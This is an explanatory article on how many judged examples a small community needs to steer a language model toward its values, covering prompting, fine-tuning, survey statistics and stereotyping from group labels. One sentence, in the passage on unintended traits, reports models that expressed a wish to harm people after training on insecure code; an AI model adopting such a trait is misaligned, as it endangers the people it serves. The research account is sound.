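# How much data a small community needs to steer a language model toward its values

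## What steering a model toward a community's values involves

Steering a language model means changing how an existing model answers so that it follows values someone has stated or demonstrated. Here the values belong to a community, such as a congregation, an Indigenous nation, a patients' group or an online forum. Most attempts to align language models with human values aim either at one standard for every user or at the preferences of a single person. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) describes the community as a middle ground, because its members agree often enough for a developer to pool their judgments, and one model per group costs far less than one per person. Small communities are harder to serve because they may be able to supply only a few hundred examples of what they want.

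### Where a model's default answers come from

A developer builds a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of books, web pages and conversations. To continue a sermon or a forum quarrel plausibly, it has to learn what a preacher or an angry poster would probably write next. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the result as a model that can simulate many characters. In post-training, the developer uses dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the Assistant answers the way the developer wants. Marks and colleagues see this as refining one of the many characters the model can simulate, though they are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior the account covers.

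The choice of post-training data determines many of the values the Assistant expresses. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained the same pretrained models on each of two public datasets and tracked their stances on 11 contested topics, with 50 questions on each topic. After training on WildChat, a set of real conversations with GPT-3.5, the average probability that a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters took a neutral stance on immigration rose by 38 percentage points. After training on Alpaca, a machine-written set of task instructions, the same model moved 15 points toward supporting immigration and hardly at all toward neutrality. The WildChat shift was nearly complete within the first tenth of training. Later training on preferences changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets tend to express the same values. All the models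 had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so larger models may not shift by the same amounts.

Some values are also more common in the data than others, and these need not be the most common among people. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work in which five GPT models gave answers closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, and attributes part of such tilts to raters who come mostly from rich Western societies. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) had 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India choose among chatbot answers that differed in values, then compared their choices with what 21 models wrote for the same requests. In every country, people's choices ranged widely from secular to traditional and from stressing self-expression to stressing security.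 The models' English answers were almost all secular and self-expressive, and matched 41 percent of people's preferences. Newer models have since replaced many of those 21, but a community with other values should still expect a model's default answers to lean away from those values.

### The ways of specifying values

Each method starts from a base model, which here means the existing model that a community takes as given and does not train itself.

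A system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator places before every conversation. It can contain a description of the community or a list of rules, and it doesn't change the model's weights. This method works with any hosted model, meaning one that a company runs on its own computers and rents out.

Few-shot prompting places a handful of examples in the prompt for the model to imitate. An example is one case and the community's verdict on it, and a demonstration is an example made up of a prompt and the answer the community wants. This method also changes only the prompt, so a hosted model is enough.

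Retrieval keeps a larger store of examples or texts outside the model. A search program finds the ones closest to the current question and adds them to the prompt. The community needs somewhere to run the search, but it doesn't need access to the model's weights.

A constitution is a list or essay of principles for how a model should behave. A community can put it in the prompt or give it to a judge model, which is a language model that grades another model's answers. It can also have a model use the constitution to write synthetic training data, made up of many dialogues that spell out the principles. Training a model on this data changes its weights, so the community needs access to them.

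Fine-tuning on the community's own examples changes the model's weights directly. LoRA takes less compute than full fine-tuning because it freezes the base model and trains only an adapter, a small set of extra weights (usually under 1 percent of the total). Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce demonstrations. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on preference pairs, each with a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one, to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. A community can also train a reward model, which scores answers by how much a person or group would like them, and use the scores to choose or reinforce answers.

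Fine-tuning requires either open weights, which anyone may download, or a company that sells the training as a service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning on May 7, 2026 to organizations that had never used it, and remaining customers can start no new jobs from January 6, 2027. Models they have already tuned will run until OpenAI retires the base model. Open-weight models have grown, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026), with 975 billion parameters, is far too large for a congregation to run in its office. The same company rents out the hardware, and its *One Year of Tinker* (2026) lists models from 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters that customers can train on their own data, including OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models. A newcomer can therefore still fine-tune a large model, but not the ones that OpenAI offers only as a hosted service.

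### What counts as success

The basic measure is the adherence rate, the share of test cases where the community accepts the model's answer. Sample efficiency is how much a method raises that rate per example the community supplies. A method that raises adherence from 50 to 70 percent with 20 examples is more sample-efficient than one that needs 200, even if the second would eventually reach a higher rate.

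Reliability is how consistently a model behaves when the same question is repeated or reworded. Two models with the same adherence rate can differ in reliability. One may fail on the same fifth of topics every time, while the other fails one time in five on every topic. A community could warn its members about the first much more easily. Durability is how well steering survives long conversations, pressure from users, later training and replacement of the base model. The gradual loss of the steered behavior during a single conversation is called drift.

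### People, cases and synthetic text

When a study reports how much data it used, the figure may count people, cases or machine-written text. The number of people asked determines how well the verdicts represent the community, and the number of cases judged determines how much of the range of possible questions they cover. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, 15,000 participants saw 20 prompts each, which makes 300,000 choices, but there were only 60 different prompts. Each prompt drew about 5,000 choices, enough to measure opinion on it very precisely, but those choices don't bear directly on any other question. CommunityBench covers many more questions, with 12,149 test questions from 6,919 Reddit communities. That is an average of fewer than two per community, which is useful for comparing models but nearly useless for learning what any one forum values.

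Synthetic text is easier to produce than judged cases. A model can turn 300 judged cases into 30,000 training dialogues, and the extra volume may make the training more effective. But all the information those dialogues contain about the community still comes from the 300 cases. The model fills in the rest with guesses that tend toward its own defaults.

A community of 200 members might be able to collect 300 judged cases. A case might consist of a user's message and two possible replies. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the message is "I'm struggling with a loss", and one reply offers the comfort of faith while the other observes that healing takes time. A judgment is one member's verdict on one case. If one member judges each case, the community needs 300 judgments, or one or two per person. If ten members judge each case, it needs 3,000 judgments, or 15 per person, and learns where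 members disagree, but it still has only 300 cases. It must divide these between steering the model and testing it, since a model that has seen a case may repeat the verdict without having learned the value behind it.

The replies being judged also have to differ in the values they express, or the verdicts will reflect little beyond taste in style. When Zhang and colleagues drew four replies from a model in the usual way, a traditional reply appeared in only 15 percent of sets on average. When they asked a single model to write four replies representing "diverse values", without naming any, the share rose to 60 percent.

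### Why a few hundred examples might be enough

The models in that experiment could already write the traditional reply but seldom did so by default. If most of what a community wants is like this, its examples only need to select a behavior the base model already has, which should take far less data than teaching a new one. The general form of this idea is the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model acquires its knowledge and abilities almost entirely in pretraining and later training selects which of them to show. The hypothesis dates from LIMA, a 2023 model fine-tuned on 1,000 demonstrations. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) gives the same explanation for a newer result, in which fine-tuning on 1,000 samples brought a model level with OpenAI's o1-preview on reasoning, presumably because the model already had the ability.

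Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, give the arithmetic of selection. Let p be the probability that the base model gives an answer and q the probability after training. R is the reward that the training signal attaches to the answer, and β is the strength with which training holds the model near its starting point. For two answers a and b to the same prompt, the best trade-off between reward and staying close satisfies

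log [q(a) / q(b)] = log [p(a) / p(b)] + [R(a) − R(b)] / β

Suppose the base model gives the secular reply 20 times as often as the religious one. The religious reply becomes more likely than the secular one once its advantage in reward, divided by β, exceeds the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 3. If the odds were a million to one, the threshold would be about 14. Reweighting cannot help with an answer that the model has no practical chance of producing, however large the reward.

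*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measures how little information selection can take. It defines the complexity of a task as the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches a given score. The program can use a pretrained model, which doesn't count toward its length, and may contain a prompt, a compressed set of training examples or an adapter. Before adaptation, none of the three open models tested scored above 30 percent on grade-school mathematics. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest, Olmo3 32B, to 72.2 percent. Prompts did best among the shortest programs, training on a few examples did best in the middle range, and adapters did best among the longest. Post-trained models, the kind a community would normally start from, gained little from programs longer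 than about 10,000 bits, but their developers had included training data for the same tasks.

Critics of the hypothesis had pointed out that performance often keeps improving with more fine-tuning data. Vergara-Browne and colleagues accept this but reply that a short program can reach a high score without reaching the highest possible one. Two other gaps matter more for a community. Their measure counts the length of the finished program but leaves out the data and searching used to find it. Mathematics also comes with an answer key, whereas a community has only its own verdicts to check against. Apart from the wording of the cases, 300 choices between two replies hold at most 300 bits, about a fifteenth of the length of the mathematics program. How many bits a community's values would take is unknown.

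Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, tested pretrained Llama 2 and Mistral models on open-ended and controversial questions. Both models have 7 billion parameters and are long superseded. The prompt contained three sample exchanges and a summary of what the post-trained version had answered. On the open-ended questions, the closest of five replies from the pretrained Llama 2 shared about as many words with the post-trained model's answer (0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1) as that model's own repeated answers shared with each other (0.34). The experiment shows that the pretrained model could produce such answers, but because the summary supplied their content, it is weaker evidence that three examples alone could elicit them. Lake and colleagues add that the experiment does not cover information the pretrained model lacks, and they call this lack a crucial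 source of the underrepresentation of other cultures.

Selection should fail where there is such a gap. If a nation's mourning customs never appeared in the pretraining data, no verdict can bring them out. *Continually self-improving AI* treats pretraining as a limit that later training cannot raise. Li and Liu are less strict, because demonstrations can add material that the base model would never have produced. On their view a community can still supply what is missing, but it is then teaching the model new material rather than selecting from what it can already produce, and a few hundred cases have to cover much more.

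Selection can also give a model traits the community didn't ask for. Marks and colleagues argue that training on an answer makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it. They cite an experiment in which a model trained on written statements that an assistant named Pangolin answers in German then did so itself, without seeing any German examples. This is encouraging for communities that would rather write principles than collect cases. They also cite models that expressed a wish to harm people after training on insecure computer code. A congregation whose 300 cases all show deference to elders could get an assistant that defers on medical questions too.

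Selection is still only a hypothesis about values, and the best measurements of it come from other tasks. If it holds, adherence should rise steeply over the first few dozen examples and then flatten, and a good prompt should work nearly as well as fine-tuning. Communities that barely appear in the pretraining data should gain least, and models do score worse on Reddit's smaller forums. If adherence instead kept rising with every additional hundred examples, or if only fine-tuning could achieve it, that would suggest the examples were teaching the model something new.

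## How much a few hundred judgments say about a community

A set of judgments is a small survey. Some members judge some cases, and the community hopes their answers represent what every member would say about any question the model might receive. No steering method can recover what the survey missed, so it helps to know how much information about the community 300 judgments contain before choosing a method.

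### One vote per case or three

Suppose a randomly chosen member sides with the community's majority on any given case with probability q. The majority of three independent voters then matches the community's majority with probability 3q² − 2q³. If q is 75 percent, three voters match it 84 percent of the time, and five voters match it 90 percent of the time.

With 300 judgments, a community can judge 300 cases once each, and about 225 of the verdicts will match the community's majority. Or it can judge 100 cases three times each and take the majority vote on each case, and about 84 will match. Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved in *Don't Label Twice* that, when the total number of judgments is large enough, single votes are better for finding out which of two classifiers agrees with the majority more often. A model that chooses between two replies is such a classifier. Suppose one model picks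 the reply the community's majority prefers on 80 percent of cases and another does on 70 percent. Because a quarter of single votes are wrong, the measured gap shrinks from 10 points to 5 on average, while with three-vote majorities it shrinks only to about 7. But the typical random error in the gap is about 3.5 points with 300 cases and 6 points with 100. If the models' errors are independent, the better model comes out ahead about 92 percent of the time with 300 cases judged once, and 87 percent with 100 cases judged three times.

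Dorner and Hardt also checked billions of smaller configurations by computer, and single votes did better in every case. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports the same pattern in real ratings: rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. The evidence on training data is more mixed. Dorner and Hardt cite one study in which single labels on more cases worked better for fine-tuning language models, and an older one in which repeated labels worked better for decision trees when the labels were very unreliable.

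Collecting three votes per case helps even less when members are more divided on some cases than on others. If members side with the majority 95 percent of the time on half the cases and 55 percent on the rest, the average is still 75 percent, but the majority of three matches the community's view only 78 percent of the time.

### How many members to ask

These figures assume that votes are independent, but a member who judges one case strictly is likely to judge others strictly too. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), three annotators for each of three Arabic dialects marked online comments as sexist or not. The three Moroccan annotators read the same comments, but the share they marked as sexist differed by up to 22 percentage points. The largest difference among the three Egyptian annotators was under 4 points.

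Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of judgments per member and ρ (rho) is the correlation between two judgments by the same member. Dividing the number of judgments by the design effect gives the number of independent judgments they are worth. If 20 members give 15 judgments each and ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 3.8, and the 300 judgments are worth about 79. If 150 members give two each, the same 300 are worth 250. Asking the 20 members for more would not help much, because at this correlation their judgments can never be worth more than 20 / 0.2, or 100, independent ones.

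Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, derive a similar limit for reward models. With a fixed number of raters, their bound on the gap between a model's training error and its error across the whole population never falls to zero, however many examples each rater judges. For a given number of judgments, the bound is lowest when each comes from a different person, though they accept that this may not be feasible.

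In practice the correction can be large. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, simulated comparisons between an ideal model and a slightly worse one, using social media comments that people had rated in batches of 20. Detecting the difference in accuracy took 500 ratings when the simulation ignored who had given each rating, and 2,500 when it kept each batch's raters together. On some other measures the requirement only doubled. The design effect gives a fivefold increase for batches of 20 when ρ is about 0.21, but the match is rough because the simulated budgets rose in coarse steps. A community can estimate its own ρ by having a dozen members judge the same 20 or so cases. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, explains how to split the variation in such a pilot into components and calculate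 how many raters and items a target reliability needs.

Small communities have one statistical advantage, which is that they can ask a large share of their members. To estimate a yes-or-no view within 10 points at 95 percent confidence, a pollster needs n₀ = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.1², or about 96 people from a very large population. For a community of N members the finite-population correction reduces this to

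n = n₀ / (1 + (n₀ − 1) / N)

which is about 65 when N is 200, and about 33 when N is 50. That is the price of one question, so at this precision 300 judgments would cover fewer than five questions in the community of 200 and about nine in the community of 50. The correction also applies only to people. Asking all 200 members removes the sampling error in their view of a case, but the supply of possible cases is unlimited, and 300 remain a small sample of it.

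The formula assumes that the community picks members at random, but volunteers are rarely a random sample. Zhang and colleagues had trouble with this even in a paid project, the Community Alignment dataset, a separate set of judgments they collected after their survey. They report that annotators over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. In India, 69 percent of the annotators were men. A congregation that collects its judgments through a web form could easily miss the elders whose views it most wants.

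### Disagreement measured within groups

The 75 percent figure is an assumption, and measured agreement varies with the group and the question. The three annotators for each dialect in *What Majority Labels Hide* were unanimous on 65.9 percent of comments. If every comment were equally divisive, each annotator would have sided with the majority about 87 percent of the time. At 75 percent, three people would be unanimous on 44 percent of cases.

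Online forums look more divided. Lin and Wei estimated how each Reddit community's votes were spread over about four replies to a post. The mean entropy, a measure of how evenly votes are spread, was 1.54 bits, which is equivalent to an even split among about three replies. An even split among four would score 2 bits. The estimate probably overstates the disagreement, since Reddit users can vote for several replies and the method of reconstructing the votes evens them out somewhat.

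Many preference datasets cannot show this kind of disagreement. PRISM, for example, a 2024 dataset of judgments by 1,500 people from 75 countries, has only one judge per prompt. The Community Alignment dataset, by contrast, has 2,582 prompts that at least ten people judged. In the earlier survey, Zhang and colleagues found that on everyday requests such as travel tips or writing help, countries differed little on their two scales of values, while people within each country differed widely.

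Even a community with a recognizable overall pattern of values may disagree about many of its 300 cases. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) used language models to turn survey answers from 100 people in each of 20 countries into about 500,000 synthetic preference pairs. In a check on five of the countries, a simple classifier identified a person's country from their survey answers 89 percent of the time, against 20 percent by chance. But the survey asked about values directly, and the classifier combined all of a person's answers, so its accuracy doesn't show that people from the same country agree on any particular question.

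Some of this disagreement is error, but much of it seems to be real. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined posts that annotators had labeled as hateful, offensive or neither, along with the words they had highlighted as the basis for each label. On disputed posts, the highlighted words overlapped about as much between pairs of annotators who chose different labels (0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1) as between pairs who chose the same label (0.57). Those who disagreed had evidently considered the same words but had different standards for what counts as hateful or offensive.

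People's judgments also change over time. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), a community annotator rated some of the same images again after six months. Agreement between the two rounds was 0.54, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Most changes were between adjacent scores, apparently because the annotator had grown more critical. This was one person, so the result shows only that such shifts happen. A community could check how stable its own judgments are by having the same people judge 20 or 30 cases again after a few months.

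### Majority, distribution or subgroups

Whether disagreement should count as error depends on what the community wants to learn. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) distinguishes between using fallible raters to recover one true label and matching the spread of views that a group holds. It notes that the best use of a labeling budget depends on which of these is the goal.

Capturing a single majority view takes the fewest judgments and gives the model one clear target. It suits a congregation with settled doctrine, or a nation whose council has the authority to decide. A community short of judges might also ask members what is typical of the group instead of what they prefer. Agarwal and colleagues did this with 176 evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan, because representative panels are hard to recruit at that scale. Zhang and colleagues told their annotators to give only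 their own opinion. Asking about typicality draws more information from a few well-informed judges, but a dissenting member may then vote against their own view.

Majority voting can almost completely hide a minority's views from a model trained on the verdicts. Suppose 10 percent of a patients' group has a rare form of the illness and consistently prefers different answers about treatment. If one member judges each case, the minority's view appears in about 10 percent of the verdicts, where it looks like noise. If three members judge each case and the majority wins, that view appears in fewer than 3 percent. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, the three models tested sided with the majority on about 70 percent of the disputed posts.

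Recording the distribution of views shows how divided the judges were. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* points out that two cases can have the same majority label even though one vote was nearly tied and the other lopsided. Seeing the difference takes several judges per case. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) simulated comparisons between two models, using response patterns fitted to real datasets. For every dataset, 1,000 judgments or fewer were enough to compare the models on at least one measure, nearly always with more than ten people judging each case. The simulations treated all judgments as independent, so the true requirement is probably higher.

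*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) found that some purposes require fewer annotators per item than others. In a task with three possible labels, three annotators per item gave 81 percent of the possible improvement in matching the distribution of labels, but only 51 percent of the possible improvement in ranking items by how much people disagreed about them. Twenty annotators per item gave 89 percent of the improvement in ranking. With ten annotators per item, 300 judgments cover 30 items, which is far too few to show what a community thinks across the range of questions it might ask.

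Knowing the distribution of preferences also doesn't settle what the model should say. Barreto and colleagues imagine a question on which 51 percent of people prefer one answer and 49 percent another. Always giving the more popular answer leaves 49 percent unhappy every time, while giving each answer in proportion to its support leaves everyone unhappy about half the time. They conclude that the model should adapt to the person asking. For many questions, the model can instead give both views and say that members are divided, but a community can only ask for this if it knows which questions divide it.

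Modeling subgroups separately makes sense when disagreement depends on a known trait, such as age or type of illness. If two equal halves of a community want opposite answers and each half is 90 percent agreed, a single answer satisfies 50 percent of members, while an answer chosen by subgroup satisfies 90 percent. But this requires identifying the subgroup of whoever is asking and collecting judgments from each subgroup. A random sample of 300 judgments would include only about 30 from a subgroup that makes up a tenth of the community. If that subgroup has 20 members, estimating its view on one question within 10 percentage points requires asking 17 of them. Barreto and colleagues add that where people mostly agree, a model that distinguishes between them may need more examples to perform as well as one that doesn't.

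A community can put off this decision by storing each verdict separately under an anonymous member number. It could have 200 cases judged once and another ten judged by ten people each, again 300 judgments in all. The 200 would cover a broad range of situations, and the ten would show roughly how divided members are. If members are nearly unanimous, the community can use the majority view with little worry.

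### What each kind of feedback conveys

Members can give more detailed feedback than a choice between two replies. The times below are rough estimates for answers of about 100 words, based on ordinary reading and typing speeds.

| Feedback | What it conveys | What it leaves open | Member's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A complete answer, with its content and tone | Which of its features matter | 5 to 10 minutes |
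| Preference pair | Which of two replies is better (at most 1 bit) | Why, and whether either is acceptable | About 1 minute |
| Score from 1 to 5 | How good one reply is (at most 2.3 bits) | Why, and what this member means by a 3 | About 30 seconds |
| Written reason | The feature that decided the verdict | How much that feature weighs elsewhere | 1 minute extra |
| General rule | A verdict on a whole class of cases | Exceptions, and conflicts with other rules | Minutes to write, perhaps a meeting to agree |

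At these rates, 300 preference pairs take five hours of members' time, and 300 demonstrations take about 40 hours. Zhang and colleagues paid annotators between $28 and $90 an hour. At that pay, the pairs would cost $140 to $450 and the demonstrations $1,120 to $3,600. Their annotators chose the best of four replies, so each choice yields three preference pairs.

The extra minute an annotator spends giving a reason is probably the best use of time in the table. If an annotator only picks one reply about a toddler who is slow to talk, the choice could reflect the reply's length, warmth or advice. One annotator in the Community Alignment dataset explained that the preferred reply gave measured advice and recognized that each child develops at their own pace, a reason that applies to many other questions about children. Written feedback also did better than scores in experiments that compared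 them. Reasons help catch careless judging as well. Zhang and colleagues audited them and removed more than 350 annotators who failed this or other checks.

General rules cover the most situations per minute of members' time, but people can't always say what they want in advance. Barreto and colleagues argue for collecting choices because people often can't fully explain why they prefer one answer to another. Judging cases also exposes disagreements that a list of rules can hide. For example, members who agree that the assistant should "respect elders" may split when an elder's advice conflicts with a doctor's.

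A community also has to choose between many quick verdicts and fewer careful ones. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) priced a good label at $1 and a weak one at 10 cents, then fine-tuned models on different mixtures. Weak labels alone worked best with a budget of $64 or less, a mixture between $256 and $1,024, and good labels alone above $1,024. At these prices, 300 careful judgments would cost $300, which falls in the middle range, so a community with that budget might do best to combine quick verdicts from many members with a smaller number that a committee has discussed. But the prices were arbitrary, and the tasks were reading and commonsense questions with known answers.

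### Which cases to judge

Only cases drawn at random from the questions members actually ask directly show how often a model satisfies the community. They are an inefficient way to steer the model, because many will confirm what it already does. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, people chose among four replies, one of which was the model's default. The default's share of choices ranged from 35 percent in India to 61 percent in the United States. If a community approves of the default on half its questions, about half of a random sample will call for no change to the model.

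Cases where the base model errs are more useful for steering, but finding them takes work. If the model gets 30 percent of questions wrong, members have to read about 670 answers to find 200 errors. Asking members to report bad answers they come across takes less work, though it overrepresents the complaints of heavy users. A collection made up only of errors can also make the model overcorrect. If members prefer the religious reply in every case, the model may start to bring religion into its answers to requests for a bread recipe, so the collection should include some cases where members prefer the default reply.

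A few hundred judgments can't be used to measure how often a model errs if the prompts were chosen to bring out differences. Agarwal and colleagues showed evaluators 36 prompts, chosen from 900 because two models' answers to them differed most in automated scores. This made differences in values easier to see, but the evaluators' choices can't be used to estimate how often the models would differ in ordinary use.

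Contested cases are the most useful for finding out where members disagree, but they make the least useful single-vote training data because the verdict depends on who was asked. *Adaptive Data Collection for Latin-American Community-sourced Evaluation of Stereotypes (LACES)* (2025) sorted its items by how much people's scores varied. About 40 percent of those with two or more ratings showed no variation, and the study treated the 20 percent with the most variation as controversial. This filter is crude with so few ratings, because two members will agree half the time on a question that splits the community evenly and disagree 18 percent of the time on one that splits it 90 to 10. Disagreement between two judges is therefore a reason to ask more people, and agreement is weak evidence of consensus.

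Well-chosen cases don't help if the candidate replies don't differ in values. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B, a model since superseded, to prefer traditional values, using about 5,500 prompts and a judge model in place of human raters. They kept the prompts and judge the same and changed only the candidate replies. When the candidates were ordinary samples from one model, the trained version beat the original in 50 percent of comparisons, no better than chance. When the candidates were generated by asking for replies with diverse values, it won 82 percent.

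## Describing the community in a system prompt

A system prompt is the easiest way to steer a model, because the community only has to write it. A language model writes its answer one word (or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it calculates a probability for every possible next word from all the text so far. The system prompt is part of that text in every conversation, so it shifts the probabilities throughout each answer. If the prompt is deleted, the model returns to its default behavior. The prompt's influence can also fade during a long conversation.

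Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) measured such shifts in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*. In one case they asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to rate how offensive a Reddit comment was on a five-point scale. The comment criticized men who tell women what to do with their bodies. By default the model gave "not offensive at all" a probability of almost zero. When a line before the question told it to answer as a woman, that probability rose to 84 percent. But only two of the four women who had rated the comment chose "not offensive at all". One chose the middle of the scale and one chose "very offensive".

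A community can write a system prompt without any judged examples, but it needs some to test the prompt. Without examples, the model can draw only on what it learned about the community in pretraining and on the description in the prompt. If the prompt gives only the community's name, the model relies entirely on pretraining.

### What a name is worth

Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *STEER-BENCH*, tested how well models can answer for 30 contrasting pairs of Reddit communities, such as r/Parenting and r/Childfree. For each topic that a pair had in common, GPT-4o read 50 comments from each side. It then wrote multiple-choice questions with four options and marked the answer each community would give. Thirteen models answered the questions under five conditions:

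- the question alone
- 12 sample answers from the community on other topics
- the community's name
- 12 sample answers on the same topic
- the name and the 12 answers on the same topic

Giving the name raised average accuracy from about 50 to 53 percent. Most of the larger models gained between 5 and 8 points, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest with the name alone, at 62 percent. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest score under any condition, 65 percent, when given both the name and the sample answers. Newer models have since replaced all 13 models tested.

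Chen and colleagues set the best model's 65 percent against 81 percent for human experts, but the two figures are not comparable. The human figure is a Cohen's kappa of 0.815, which measures agreement corrected for chance. It compares GPT-4o's answers with the combined verdict of four volunteers, who chose between two options instead of four. If both options were equally common, a kappa of 0.815 would mean about 91 percent raw agreement. With the same correction, the model's 65 percent becomes about 0.53. People familiar with the communities still did clearly better, though on an easier version of the task. Both figures also measure agreement with GPT-4o's reading of the comments, which may differ from what members think.

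Naming a community in a system prompt works best when people have written about it at length. Gerard, Chang and Volkova (2025), in *Community-Aligned Behavior Under Uncertainty*, used one-line prompts such as "You are a Russian war blogger analyzing events from a pro-Russian perspective". They compared how often the models and the real bloggers disputed a report, asked for evidence or suspended judgment. The prompted models came close to the bloggers' pattern, as did fine-tuned models, even after the researchers had suppressed the models' knowledge of the event. The other groups in the study, Ukrainian military bloggers and American partisans, have also been written about at length, unlike a congregation of 200 people.

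### Longer profiles and smaller communities

CommunityBench gives the model more than a name. Lin and Wei had GPT-4o condense each community's 50 most upvoted posts into a profile, and they put the profile in the prompt. One of the tasks was to pick, from about four real comments, the one the community preferred. Chance would be about 25 percent. The best of 17 models, DeepSeek-V3, was right 40 percent of the time, and GPT-4o 39 percent. (DeepSeek-V3 had come last in STEER-BENCH, which Chen and colleagues put down to training on mostly non-English text. Its first place here makes that explanation doubtful.)

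Lin and Wei asked GPT-4o to write profiles with only three or four short points about the group's identity and values, and no quotations. When they compared three levels of detail, accuracy was lowest with basic facts about the forum, higher with the written summary, and highest with raw conversations, so the summary had evidently left out something the models could use.

Accuracy was also lower for smaller communities, which Lin and Wei attribute to the smaller amount of data available about them. The prompt included a profile for small communities too, so the profile's few abstract points apparently did not make up for the missing training data.

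In another task from the same paper, GPT-4o was given a question, several comments and the votes for each, and it picked the right community from a list of profiles 84 percent of the time. With the votes hidden, it kept 92 percent of that accuracy. This suggests it was mostly recognizing what the community talks about, which is much easier than identifying what its members prefer.

Some of the errors on CommunityBench probably come from the votes themselves. Reddit votes show which comments readers liked, on a larger scale than any survey could. But people who don't belong to a community can often vote in it, and a comment may do well because it was funny or early. Reddit also publishes only upvotes minus downvotes, so a score of 5 could mean 10 votes against 5 or 100 against 95. Lin and Wei estimate the hidden counts and compare the options by their estimated upvotes, so a comment that thousands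 of people saw can rank above one that few people saw but nearly all of them liked. Members may also upvote comments that they wouldn't want from an assistant. In a patients' forum, they may upvote a bitter joke about a drug company and still want a plain answer about the drug. The 40 percent therefore can't be read as an adherence rate.

Results on newer models are similar. *Handle with CARE* (Wen, Lim and Ma, 2026) compared comments that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote on Covid-19 news stories with the real reactions of 207 Reddit communities. Naming the community made the models' comments more like that community's overall, for example in how negative they tended to be, but helped much less with particular stories. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the community's attitude (positive, negative or neutral) on 63 percent of stories without the name and 62 percent with it, while Gemini 3.1 Pro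 went from 59 to 63 percent. There was little room to improve, since even the most upvoted real comment matched only 68 percent of the time.

The effect on tone varied by community. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, adding the name improved the match for 95 communities and worsened it for 75. Wen and colleagues then added the community's official description of itself and told the model to reason step by step before commenting. This improved the match for 53 and worsened it for 86. Because they made both changes at once, we can't tell whether the description or the reasoning caused the decline. Either way, a community shouldn't assume that a prompt that helped another group will help its own.

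### Why group labels invite stereotypes

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) gives two reasons why a model told to answer as a member of a group tends toward caricature. First, people rarely state their own identity when they write, so text that names a group is often about its members and may well come from outsiders. Second, training rewards the most likely continuation, which pushes the model toward one typical answer rather than the range of views within the group.

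One study compared four models from 2023 with 3,200 people across 16 identities. Some answered as themselves, and others imitated a group they didn't belong to. On several identities, including non-binary people and people with impaired vision, the models' answers were often closer to the outsiders' imitations than to the members' own answers. When GPT-4 was asked to answer a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it said its views were "rooted more in the sounds, words, and feelings described to me". A patients' group that names only its illness in the system prompt could get answers that tie every opinion to the illness.

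Replacing the group's name with demographic details doesn't solve the problem. Occhipinti and colleagues tested 23 open-weight models on three rating tasks and scored, from 0 to 1, how closely each model's spread of ratings matched that of the group it was told to represent. For post-trained models, adding a demographic profile made almost no difference on average, though the match improved for some groups and worsened for others. A profile naming a Black rater reduced the match with Black raters by 0.033 across all tasks and by 0.074 on offensive comments. Adding a second label could make the loss larger, and for Black women the match on offensive comments fell by 0.087, the largest drop in the study.

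The models exaggerated some differences between groups and added others that were barely present in the human ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters scored comments as 0.05 more offensive than the average rater did, but the profile for Black raters raised the models' scores by 0.08. Women's ratings were almost the same as the average, yet the profile for women raised the models' scores by 0.04. Models without post-training improved for every group, so Occhipinti and colleagues suspect that post-training causes the problem. *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and also found no consistent benefit from adding demographics.

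Changing how the prompt conveys an identity can help somewhat. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) reviews prompts from 47 earlier papers and finds that they differ in how they assign the role and which words they use to signal the group. When Wang and colleagues replaced labels such as "Black man" with names that suggest the identity, such as "Darnell Pierre", the answers often came closer to those of real members but still did not match them. Names are of little use to a congregation or a forum, which has no typical surname. Such a community can instead rely less on its label and write down what it wants.

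### Stating priorities

Descriptions of values have an advantage over labels because they state what matters to people, so the model doesn't have to infer it from who they are. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) found that written descriptions of people's values carried more information about their ratings than demographics did.

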